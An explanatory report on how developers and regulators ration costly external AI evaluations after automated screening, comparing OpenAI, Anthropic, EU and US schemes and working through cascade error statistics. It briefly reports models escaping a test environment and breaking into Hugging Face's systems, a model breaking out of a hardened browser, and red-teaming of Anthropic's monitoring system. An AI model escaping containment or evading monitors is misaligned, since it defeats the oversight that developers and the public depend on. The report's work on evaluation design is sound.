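# Allocating scarce external evaluations after automated screening of AI models

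## What is being allocated, and why is it scarce?

Developers test AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as giving practical help with building a biological weapon, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who supervise them. Software can run many of these tests cheaply on every new version. Independent experts cost far more and can take weeks to examine a model, and few people are qualified to do this work. A company, regulator or testing body with more models than experts can examine has to decide how to allocate the experts' time.

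One answer is to test in two tiers. Every model first gets an *automated screen*, a set of cheap tests that software runs and scores. Some models then get an *external evaluation*, a costly examination by experts outside the company that built the model. Factories that inspect a few items from each batch, and hospitals that follow a cheap screening test with an expensive diagnostic one, have dealt with the same problem for decades, and much of the statistics they use also applies here.

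### What the two tiers do and what they cost

An automated screen gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. Software can check some results directly, for example by running tests on a program the model has repaired. Others need an *automated judge*, a language model that scores another model's outputs in place of a human expert. Many newer tests cost more because they let the model act as an agent, using tools and working through a task over many steps.

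The price of automated screening is still low. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of $163 for one run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and roughly $800 for running one agent on eight benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports higher figures for three leading models, with a pass over SWE-bench Verified costing several hundred dollars and a benchmark with longer tasks costing more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. Safety tests cost similar amounts. *Risky-Bench* (2026) put each of seven agents through about 1,000 task runs at an estimated $50 to $500 per agent, although the paper's own token counts and listed prices imply about $1,050 for the most expensive one. These figures cover fees for using the models, but not the labour of writing and maintaining the tests, which a developer pays for once and can spread over every model it screens. At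 $800 each, the fees for screening 200 models would total $160,000.

External evaluation takes several forms. In expert red-teaming, specialists such as virologists or security researchers try to get the model to give help it should refuse, and follow up whatever looks promising. A laboratory study measures the model's effect on people. Researchers might ask novices to carry out a biological procedure, half of them with the model's help and half without, and compare the results. This requires recruiting participants and supervising their bench work. In a review of internal evidence, evaluators read the company's incident reports and logs, interview its staff, and try to defeat the systems that monitor the model in use.

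Most of the cost of an external evaluation is skilled labour, so its length is a fair guide to its cost. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most external model evaluations. Actual evaluations have often been much shorter. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators had only about a week with two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious vulnerabilities with existing tools but usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or re-run those that failed.

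Work inside the companies began only in 2026. In March, one staff member from the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved. The incident was so large that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

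The engagements that evaluators announced in November are longer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a commitment of six people for four months, or about 24 person-months. A team of that size could complete three such engagements a year.

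### Why external evaluation is scarce

External evaluations are scarce partly because few people are qualified to do them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies. A full audit also needs a wide range of skills, which shrinks the pool further. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told *Scientific American* that an audit team has to mirror the development team role for role (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, September 2026). In his view, nobody can audit a role that has no counterpart on the audit team.

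Rules requiring evaluators to be independent are reasonable, but they further shrink an already small pool. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. These people also have the most ties to those companies. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks that no leading AI company own an evaluating organisation or have other significant business with it. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that would bar individuals from evaluating any company in which they or their immediate family hold shares.

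The size of the wider market for AI assurance, the business of checking and vouching for AI systems, doesn't show how many firms can do these evaluations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted over 524 companies in the United Kingdom's market and valued it at about £1.01 billion for 2024. The roadmap also reports that independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of that market and face numerous barriers. Assurance in this broad sense also doesn't require the skills these evaluations need. A firm may be good at checking a bank's lending software but have nobody who can judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen.

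Evaluators also need the developer's permission. Many receive only what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, which lets them query the model and read its outputs but not inspect its internal workings or retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. Deeper access can uncover dangerous capabilities that querying misses, but it also exposes trade secrets and takes up the time of the developer's staff, who have to build the safeguards and answer questions. Chiodo complains that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need access to people. If that is right, every serious evaluation takes up company engineers' time as well as the evaluators'.

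Needing a developer's permission can also make evaluators cautious. In *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a CalMatters article that Lost Coast Outpost republished in October, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says she has heard evaluators admit to being careful because they want the companies to let them back in. This is one politician's account of private conversations, but the incentive is plain enough wherever a company chooses and pays its own evaluators. The new arrangements have not removed the developer's control. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged their access narrower than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged in September.

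Krywko reports that there is no standard for a rigorous AI audit, and Kalkar and colleagues find no criteria or institutions for certifying auditors. In September 2026, California passed two laws, one creating an official designation for verification organisations and the other a register of AI auditors. Its governor also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to define an adequate audit. The lack of common terms and standards worsens the shortage because evaluators and developers have to negotiate each engagement afresh, and buyers cannot quickly tell whether a new firm is competent.

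Demand for external evaluations grows with every new version of a model, because a finding holds for the version that the evaluators examined. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore have evaluators reassess a model whenever its developer deploys an update. A model may also change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the public receives something different from what the experts tested. New laws add to demand. An Illinois statute, for example, requires yearly independent audits of the largest developers from 2028. By comparison, the *Progress Report* (2026) from METR, one of the best-known evaluators, covers March to June and lists a pre-release evaluation of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also lists a risk report on four companies and several reviews of companies' own risk assessments.

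Some of this scarcity is a matter of choice. Developers could immediately give experts longer and deeper access, and more funding would draw more people into the field over several years. But within any one year, whoever assigns the experts has to treat their number and access as nearly fixed.

### Two decisions about the same hours

One question is which models should receive any of the experts' time. Under the simplest rule, the evaluator sets an *escalation threshold*, a screen score at or above which a model goes on to external evaluation. Companies and regulators also use other triggers, such as the amount of computing power used in training.

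The other question is how many test cases the experts should run on a model once they have it, and which ones. Fifty conversations with a chemist may be enough to expose frequent failures but far too few to rule out rare ones. Both decisions draw on the same budget, since an extra week spent on one model is a week not spent on another. But they need different statistics, because choosing models requires reasoning about a whole population of models, most of them probably harmless, while choosing test cases requires reasoning about the many situations in which a single model might misbehave.

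Some evaluators doubt that finished models are the right candidates for external evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. For risks from misaligned models, METR considers periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising than assessment of one model at release. Both objections are strong where the danger lies in how a company uses its models internally. They change the list of candidates, which might then include unreleased versions or entire companies but would still be longer than the experts could work through.

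### The vocabulary, and an example with 200 releases

An *over-threshold model* is one that has the dangerous capability or behaviour in question, regardless of its test results. The escalation threshold is a score on the screen, so a model can be over-threshold and still score below it, or the reverse. The *base rate* is the share of all models, before any testing, that are over-threshold. If 4 models in a group of 20 are over-threshold, the base rate is 20%.

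Two numbers describe how well a test sorts such a group. Its *sensitivity* is the probability that it flags an over-threshold model, so a test that flags 3 of the 4 has a sensitivity of 75%. Its *false-positive rate* is the probability that it flags a model that is not over-threshold. If the test also flags 2 of the other 16 models, that rate is 12.5%.

A model's *failure rate* is the share of test cases, drawn from a stated population, on which the model behaves unacceptably. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations of a certain kind. An evaluator who samples 50 such conversations at random will see one failure on average, but about 36% of the time will see none. The rate depends on the population, so a model that fails on 2% of ordinary conversations may fail on half of those that a skilled attacker writes.

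In an invented case, developers release 200 models and updates in a year, and 10 of them are over-threshold, a base rate of 5%. The automated screen has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, so it flags 9 of the 10 over-threshold models and 19 of the other 190.

| | Screen flags | Screen passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-threshold | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not over-threshold | 19 | 171 | 190 |
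| Total | 28 | 172 | 200 |

All these figures are illustrative and do not come from a real screen. The 5% is not an estimate of how many AI models are dangerous.

Of the 28 models that the screen flags, 9 are over-threshold and 19 are not, so about two in three flags are wrong. The screen's 10% false-positive rate is the share of the 190 models not over-threshold that it flags, not the share of its flags that are wrong. A tenth of those 190 models is more than all the over-threshold models. The external evaluation has to separate the 9 from the 19. In the example, the experts also make mistakes, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

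Screening saves a lot of expert time. If an evaluation takes one team 20 business days, as the European code suggests, then examining all 200 releases would take 4,000 team-days, or 16 teams working a year of 250 days. Examining only the 28 flagged models would take 560 team-days, or a little more than two teams. Cutting each evaluation to a week would let four teams cover every release without a screen, but experts would then have time to find only the obvious vulnerabilities and would be unlikely to keep a sensitivity of 90%. However, one of the 172 models that the screen passes is over the threshold, and no expert will examine it unless some other rule requires it.

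## How do developers and regulators decide which models get outside evaluation?

Few current rules require outside evaluation simply because a model's score reaches an escalation threshold. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, each company's own staff interpret the test results and decide whether to involve outsiders. The European Union's code of practice comes closer to a fixed requirement, with two exceptions. The United States relies on voluntary government reviews and on an agreement, signed in September 2026, under which six companies will hire auditors.

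### OpenAI's scores and its Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy from 2023, covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI defines two levels for each. A model at the High level would make an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level would create a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is developing a Critical one.

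OpenAI first decides whether a model needs testing. The policy covers every frontier model it plans to release, major new agents, and any update that could plausibly reach a capability level for which OpenAI has not yet documented safeguards. If OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model already judged below High, the resulting model ordinarily needs no new safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a large jump in ability. Some updates may therefore never reach the automated screen.

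OpenAI screens models with what it calls scalable evaluations, automated tests that measure proxies for the dangerous ability. Each has an *indicative threshold*, a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best tools available, so the score approximates what a determined attacker could get from the model. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

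Staff then compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has reached the level and recommend safeguards. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it can conclude that the model has not reached the level and recommend nothing further. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts, a laboratory study or an assessment by an independent evaluator. OpenAI's promise to work with third parties applies only "when available and feasible".

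Skipping expert evaluation when a score is high can be sensible. In the example of 200 releases, a developer could put safeguards on all 28 flagged models without any external evaluation, although 19 of them would be restricted unnecessarily. Expert time is most useful where the scores leave real doubt. The scheme is weaker in how it handles low scores, because the group can close a case on the automated results alone. OpenAI says it will use periodic deep dives to check that its automated tests work, but it doesn't say when it will do them or how many models they will cover.

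OpenAI's management appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision and the board can reverse it, but nobody outside the company and its board has a vote.

OpenAI says it wants tests with "high precision and high recall", but its policy gives no figure for either. Recall is another name for sensitivity. Precision is the share of flagged models that are over the threshold, which is 9 out of 28, or 32%, in the invented example. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, objected that the policy hardly discusses the evaluations themselves, so readers have to look for them in the reports OpenAI publishes alongside its models.

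OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company complies with Californian and European law, and applies alongside the older policy. It keeps automated tests followed by judgement, but is clearer about what a score can establish. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a new level of risk, but a high score does not prove that it has. When OpenAI could not rule out a level, it has sometimes treated the model as having reached it, accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer risky models. For updated models, the company may run lighter tests to decide whether it needs further safeguards or a new report. OpenAI still "may" ask outside experts for input, but is not required to.

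In August 2026, OpenAI applied its policy to Astra, a model then in development. After expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyberattack capability. It tightened security, paused work that did not meet the new standard, and said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test the model.

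By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

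OpenAI names no outside evaluator in this account, so it is unclear whether the experts came from outside the company. The automated tests correctly flagged Astra, but one correct result is not enough to estimate how often they would miss a dangerous model.

OpenAI also arranges outside testing beyond what its policy calls for. For GPT-5, it coordinated external assessments of several abilities, including deception, planning laboratory work and offensive cybersecurity, which it describes as a supplement to its own evaluations. A major launch can attract outside evaluators regardless of how the model scores.

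These rules are changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it intended to involve outside organisations as its approach developed. It was still working on a new framework in late September, when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of a system. OpenAI wants documentation that approaches this standard before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Moving the decision from release to training would partly address Apollo Research's objection that testing a finished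 model comes too late, although a safety case that OpenAI writes for itself is not an external evaluation.

### Anthropic's move from test scores to reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once used two tiers of testing more explicitly. Under version 2, adopted in October 2024, staff first assessed whether a model was notably more capable than the last one they had tested in full. If it had improved enough on automated tests, or if six months of improvements had accumulated, they had to run a comprehensive assessment, which included tests for specific threats and a serious effort to bring out hidden abilities. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing.

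Anthropic did most of the work in both tiers itself. It sought input from outside experts, but its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. The preliminary assessment therefore did more to ration the company's own deeper testing than outsiders' time.

Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six after finding that testing every three months crowded out deeper testing. This is one company's account of its own workload, but the explanation is plausible, since the people who run routine evaluations are often the ones who could design better ones. It is a good reason to be wary of any rule that requires labor-intensive tests at short, fixed intervals.

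Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2026, relies on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains the risks from its models and why it considers them acceptable or not. External review is mandatory if a report covers "highly capable" models and Anthropic has "significantly redacted" it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, can also request a review. In other cases, Anthropic decides whether to seek one.

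Whether Anthropic must get an outside review now depends more on how much it withholds than on a model's screening score. This is reasonable, because someone independent should see the evidence that the public cannot. But Anthropic chooses what to redact, so it has considerable control over whether a review is compulsory. The redaction rule also would not require an outside check of a published report with few redactions, even if the report described a very dangerous model. A reviewer who reads a report, as METR did with part of one in October 2026, can find gaps in the company's argument, but without testing the model may have no way to discover an ability that the company's own tests missed.

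### The European Union's default and its exceptions

Developers that sign the European code, by contrast, agree to external evaluation of their most powerful models unless an exception applies. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether they sign or not.

Appendix 3.5 requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test a model in addition to the developer's own staff. The requirement applies separately to each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of human control. A developer is exempt if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified.

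Appendix 2.2 defines "similarly safe or safer", and part of the definition works as an automated screen. The developer compares the new model with an earlier one whose risks it has found acceptable. The new model must score no higher on light-weight benchmarks, except for a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that does not materially increase the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way the model could cause harm, and know of no change in its design or safeguards that would make harm more likely.

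The code's comparison of a model with its predecessor selects different models than OpenAI's screen does. OpenAI's indicative thresholds mark a level of danger, so a model can improve greatly on its predecessor and still fall below them. Under the code, that model would need outside evaluators because of the improvement, even if it were far from dangerous.

The exemption could still save much expert time. Suppose all 200 releases in the invented example fell under the code, and 160 were small updates that qualified as similarly safe. Outside evaluators would have to examine the other 40, which at 20 business days each would take 800 team-days, or a little over three teams working for a year. The saving depends on how many updates really are small and how reliably light-weight benchmarks can identify them.

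Developers are excepted from the requirement if they search for an evaluator and fail to find one, so a shortage of evaluators can suspend it. A developer in this position must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it may still release the model. The exception prevents a few busy evaluators from holding up every release in Europe, but it also gives developers less reason to pay to expand the pool of evaluators.

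Developers decide for themselves whether either exception applies and justify their decisions in a report to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for these models. The code is the only one of these schemes that requires developers to explain to a regulator why no outsider tested a model.

### Voluntary reviews and hired auditors in the United States

The United States government evaluates some models itself. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to existing arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June an executive order set up a voluntary process in which federal officials can examine the most advanced models for national security risks.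 They can do this up to about a month before release, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

Outsiders cannot judge how officials choose models under the order. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), the administration told a handful of companies in August that it would not publish the framework for these reviews. People in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew little about. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to release the framework. The testing centre's independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had the renamed centre's staff reporting informally to one of its offices.

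The White House accord of 29 September relies on auditors that the companies hire. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump, who said the companies understood "that they have to self-police" (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls.

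The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced several. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes them. Each company has until 31 December 2026 to engage an outside auditor and set up its own team to monitor the safety of its models. By then it is also to announce how it will introduce controls that, among other things, keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

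These commitments specify which companies will hire auditors and by when, but they include no test result that would trigger an examination of a particular model. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies can hire auditors a month before they have the minimum standards, which they will set themselves, that an auditor might check.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Auditors have also criticised the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, under a headline that calls the gap a "giant loophole". Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market protects auditors who work properly from competitors who undercut them. Desai's firm sells AI audits,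 and both writers would probably gain from stricter rules. But they are right about the gap, because without an accepted standard for a rigorous AI audit, a company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to do very little.

### Should outside evaluation be compulsory?

The schemes differ most in whether external evaluation is the default. In Europe, a new model gets an external evaluation unless the developer can claim an exception. Elsewhere, somebody usually has to request the evaluation.

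| Scheme | What brings in outsiders | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence than the automated scores provide | OpenAI's chief executive, advised by the group |
| Anthropic, version 2 | A comprehensive assessment, with outside experts giving input | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, version 3 | A heavily redacted report on highly capable models, or a request from the trust | Anthropic or the trust |
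| EU code | Any covered model, unless it is similarly safe or the search for evaluators fails | The developer, which answers to the AI Office |
| US government reviews | The developer volunteers; the framework is unpublished | The developer and federal officials |
| White House accord | A promise to hire an auditor by a set date | The company |

None of these rules gives a sensitivity or a false-positive rate for the tests that decide which models outsiders examine.

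Companies object to compulsory testing mainly because it could delay releases. A draft of the June executive order would have given the government 90 days to review a model. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant's account that Trump put off signing the draft after pushback from industry figures, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. The final order allows 30 days. Trump said he worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead.

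Delay is a real problem when models change this fast. OpenAI's governance framework lets the company skip updating a safety report if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A 90-day review could easily outlast interest in the model. But delay is a stronger reason to avoid long reviews of every version than to reject all compulsory review. A requirement that applied only to large gains in capability would exempt most updates.

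Some companies also object to the legal burden. Meta refused to sign the European code in 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The code does leave room for dispute, such as over what counts as a minor gain in capability. Clearer definitions would reduce that uncertainty but would also make it easier to design a model that barely qualifies for an exemption.

Security is a more serious concern. Evaluators often need a version of the model with its safeguards reduced, and they may have to run it on systems less secure than the developer's. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were running with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Each additional testing site is another place from which a model could escape. OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to the outside partners testing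 Astra, and a compulsory scheme would need to require similar controls. That would probably mean fewer evaluators, working in secure facilities or on the developer's premises.

One argument for requiring outside evaluation is that a company otherwise decides for itself whether a worrying score warrants an evaluation. The evaluation might delay its product, so even staff who decide honestly may lean towards release. Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that volunteers for a long evaluation can lose customers to one that does not. A common requirement would impose the same delay on both. It would also give evaluators work that did not depend on pleasing the company they were examining, provided that the company could not choose its own evaluator.

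Not every developer resists. In the same paper, OpenAI calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release and to support independent assessments, though it stops short of accepting a particular rule that could block a release. In Congress, a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) includes a section on audits by independent verification organisations.

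On balance, the European approach makes better use of scarce experts than a voluntary promise or a fixed schedule for every model. It requires developers to justify skipping outside evaluation, and it exempts small updates. Its weakness is that the exemption rests partly on light-weight benchmarks whose error rates nobody has published. If those benchmarks missed one dangerous model in ten, as the hypothetical screen does, a developer could follow the code in good faith and still release that model without outside testing.

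## How do the errors of the two tiers combine?

In a *cascade*, a developer sends outside experts only the models that automated screening flags, and holds back only those that the experts also flag, which can mean cancelling the release or adding safeguards first. In another design, the experts examine every model, and a flag from either tier is enough to hold it back. How many dangerous models get through depends on the design, the accuracy of each tier, and whether the tiers tend to miss the same models.

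### Multiplying the error rates

A cascade catches an over-threshold model only if the screen and then the experts flag it. Suppose the tiers err independently, so that the experts are as likely to catch an over-threshold model the screen missed as one it flagged. The cascade's sensitivity is then the product of the two sensitivities, which in the example of 200 releases is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The false-positive rates also multiply, to 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. With 10 over-threshold models and 190 others, the average results are as follows:

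| | Over-threshold | Not over-threshold | Share over-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen passes, developer releases | 1 | 171 | 0.6% |
| Screen flags, experts clear, developer releases | 0.9 | 18.05 | 4.7% |
| Both tiers flag, developer holds back | 8.1 | 0.95 | 90% |

The experts make the flags much more reliable. About two in three models that the screen flags are harmless, but among those the experts also flag, only about one in ten is harmless.

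On average, 1.9 over-threshold models still get through, 1 that the screen passed and 0.9 that the experts cleared. Even perfect experts would miss the one the screen passed, because they would never see it. A developer that held back all 28 flagged models without consulting anyone would also let only that one dangerous model through. With the screen fixed, then, experts free about 18 harmless models but also release an average of 0.9 dangerous ones. They can make releases safer only indirectly, by weeding out false alarms so that the developer can lower the escalation threshold and catch more dangerous models.

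### Why a cleared model is riskier than an unflagged one

A model that the experts cleared is about eight times as likely to be over-threshold as one the screen never flagged, even though it has passed a much more thorough test. This is because flagged models are a far riskier group to begin with.

Before any test, the odds that a model is over-threshold are 10:190, or 1:19. The screen passes 10% of over-threshold models and 90% of the others, so a pass divides the odds by 9, to 1:171, and a flag multiplies them by 9, to 9:19. The experts then clear 10% of the flagged over-threshold models and 95% of the other flagged models, so clearance divides a flagged model's odds by 9.5, to about 1:20.

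The clearance therefore roughly cancels the flag, leaving the model about as risky as an average model before testing. To make it as safe as an unflagged model, the clearance would have to divide the odds by 81. With the same false-positive rate, the experts would need a sensitivity of 98.8% instead of 90%.

Breast screening offers a parallel. *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2023) followed 45,213 women in Stockholm whom doctors had recalled after a mammogram but who had no cancer diagnosis before their next screening was due. Over 20 years, 11.3% developed breast cancer, against 7.3% of similar women whom doctors had not recalled. Missed tumours are one possible explanation, because in the first two years of follow-up the risk was about 2.6 times as high in the breast that had caused the recall and hardly higher in the other. But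 the other breast also had a raised risk in later years, which missed tumours cannot easily explain. The parallel is imperfect because a woman can develop a new cancer after screening, whereas a given version of a model either has the dangerous ability or does not.

In the invented example, cleared models make up only a tenth of releases but nearly half of the over-threshold ones. A developer should therefore watch them more closely after release than models the screen never flagged. They are also the better place to look for remaining dangerous models, since a second team would have only 19 to examine, compared with 172 unflagged models. Some unflagged models must still be checked to measure the screen's real miss rate.

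### When both tiers miss the same models

All these figures assume that the two tiers' errors are independent. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that medical researchers commonly assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically don't report how one test's results depend on another's. The assumption is doubtful for AI models, because both the screen and experts who have only a week may miss a dangerous ability that appears only after unusual prompting.

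A covariance term, c, allows for this. If s₁ is the screen's sensitivity and s₂ the experts' sensitivity across all over-threshold models, then:

cascade sensitivity = s₁ × s₂ + c

The term is positive if the tiers tend to miss the same models and negative if they tend to miss different ones. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* uses the same formula to combine tests for paratuberculosis in sheep.

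In the example, each tier would miss 1 of the 10 over-threshold models if it tested them all. If both would miss the same model, the experts catch all 9 that reach them, and the cascade's sensitivity is 0.90. If they would miss different models, the screen misses one and the experts another, which leaves 8 and a sensitivity of 0.80. The product of the tiers' sensitivities is 0.81, so c lies between −0.01 and 0.09. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the general upper limit of c as the smaller of the tiers' sensitivities minus their product.

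Shared blind spots make this cascade slightly more sensitive. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, explain that positive dependence raises the second test's sensitivity among cases the first test flagged and lowers it among those it cleared. In a cascade, the experts see only flagged models, so their lower sensitivity on cleared models doesn't affect the result.

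However, the tiers can also share false alarms. If the experts examined all 190 harmless models, they would wrongly flag 9.5 of them. If the screen had flagged those same models, the cascade would hold back all 9.5 instead of about 1, and half of the models held back would be harmless.

The two tiers can tend to miss the same models even if neither tier's result affects the other's. Suppose that 8 of the 10 over-threshold models are easy to detect and both tiers always catch them, while 2 are hard and each tier independently has an even chance of catching each one. Each tier still has a sensitivity of 90%. But both tiers miss a given hard model one time in four, so on average they both miss 5% of the 10 models. Multiplying their 10% miss rates, as if the errors were independent, would give 1%. The dependence comes entirely from some models being harder to detect than others. *A review of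 methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar effect in medicine, in which a hidden "intensity" of disease makes test results agree.

### When the second tier is a backup

Now suppose that both tiers test every model and either can hold it back. An over-threshold model gets through only if both miss it, which happens with probability:

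(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) + c

If each tier misses 10% of over-threshold models and their errors are independent, the probability that both miss a given model is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. With 10 over-threshold models a year, one would get through every ten years on average. If both tiers miss exactly the same models, the probability is 10%, and one gets through every year on average. Dependence is therefore harmful when the second tier is a backup, because a backup is useful only where the first tier fails.

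The same pair of tests can therefore perform very differently in the two designs. Pokharel and colleagues modelled a rapid COVID-19 test with a sensitivity of 70% and a laboratory test with a sensitivity of 90%. The combined sensitivity was 63% when the laboratory test was used to confirm positive results and 97% when it was used to retest negative ones. In a population of 100,000 people, 20,000 of them infected, the first design missed 7,400 infections and produced 48 false positives, while the second missed 600 and produced 3,952. The 97% assumes that the tests' errors are independent, and would be lower if the tests tended to miss the same patients.

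The product rule can badly overstate the value of a second test, as a case from Fanshawe and colleagues shows. Doctors repeated a stool test for bowel cancer in patients with symptoms, and the first round found 9 of 10 cancers. If errors were independent, as the rule assumes, counting a positive result in either round would have raised the sensitivity from 90% to 99%. It stayed at 90% because the second round missed the same cancer. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, and two runs of one test are more alike than a screen and an expert evaluation would be.

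Some AI schemes already use backups. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models a workflow in which an automated judge rejects poor AI-generated work and human reviewers check whatever it passes. The European code requires outsiders to test a model in addition to the developer's own staff, which also creates a backup if an outside finding can change the developer's decision.

In the 200-release example, having experts examine every model would take about seven times as much of their time as the cascade. If the two tiers' errors were independent, it would also hold back about 28 harmless models, and it would let through 0.1 over-threshold models a year instead of the cascade's 1.9. If their blind spots were identical, it would let through 1, the same number as holding back everything the screen flagged, because the experts would catch no dangerous models that the screen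 had missed.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

The value of a backup therefore depends on how strongly the tiers' errors are correlated. The best available measurements compare language models with one another rather than automated screens with human experts. They are still relevant because many screens use automated judges, and outside evaluators also delegate work to AI, as those who investigated the Hugging Face incident did.

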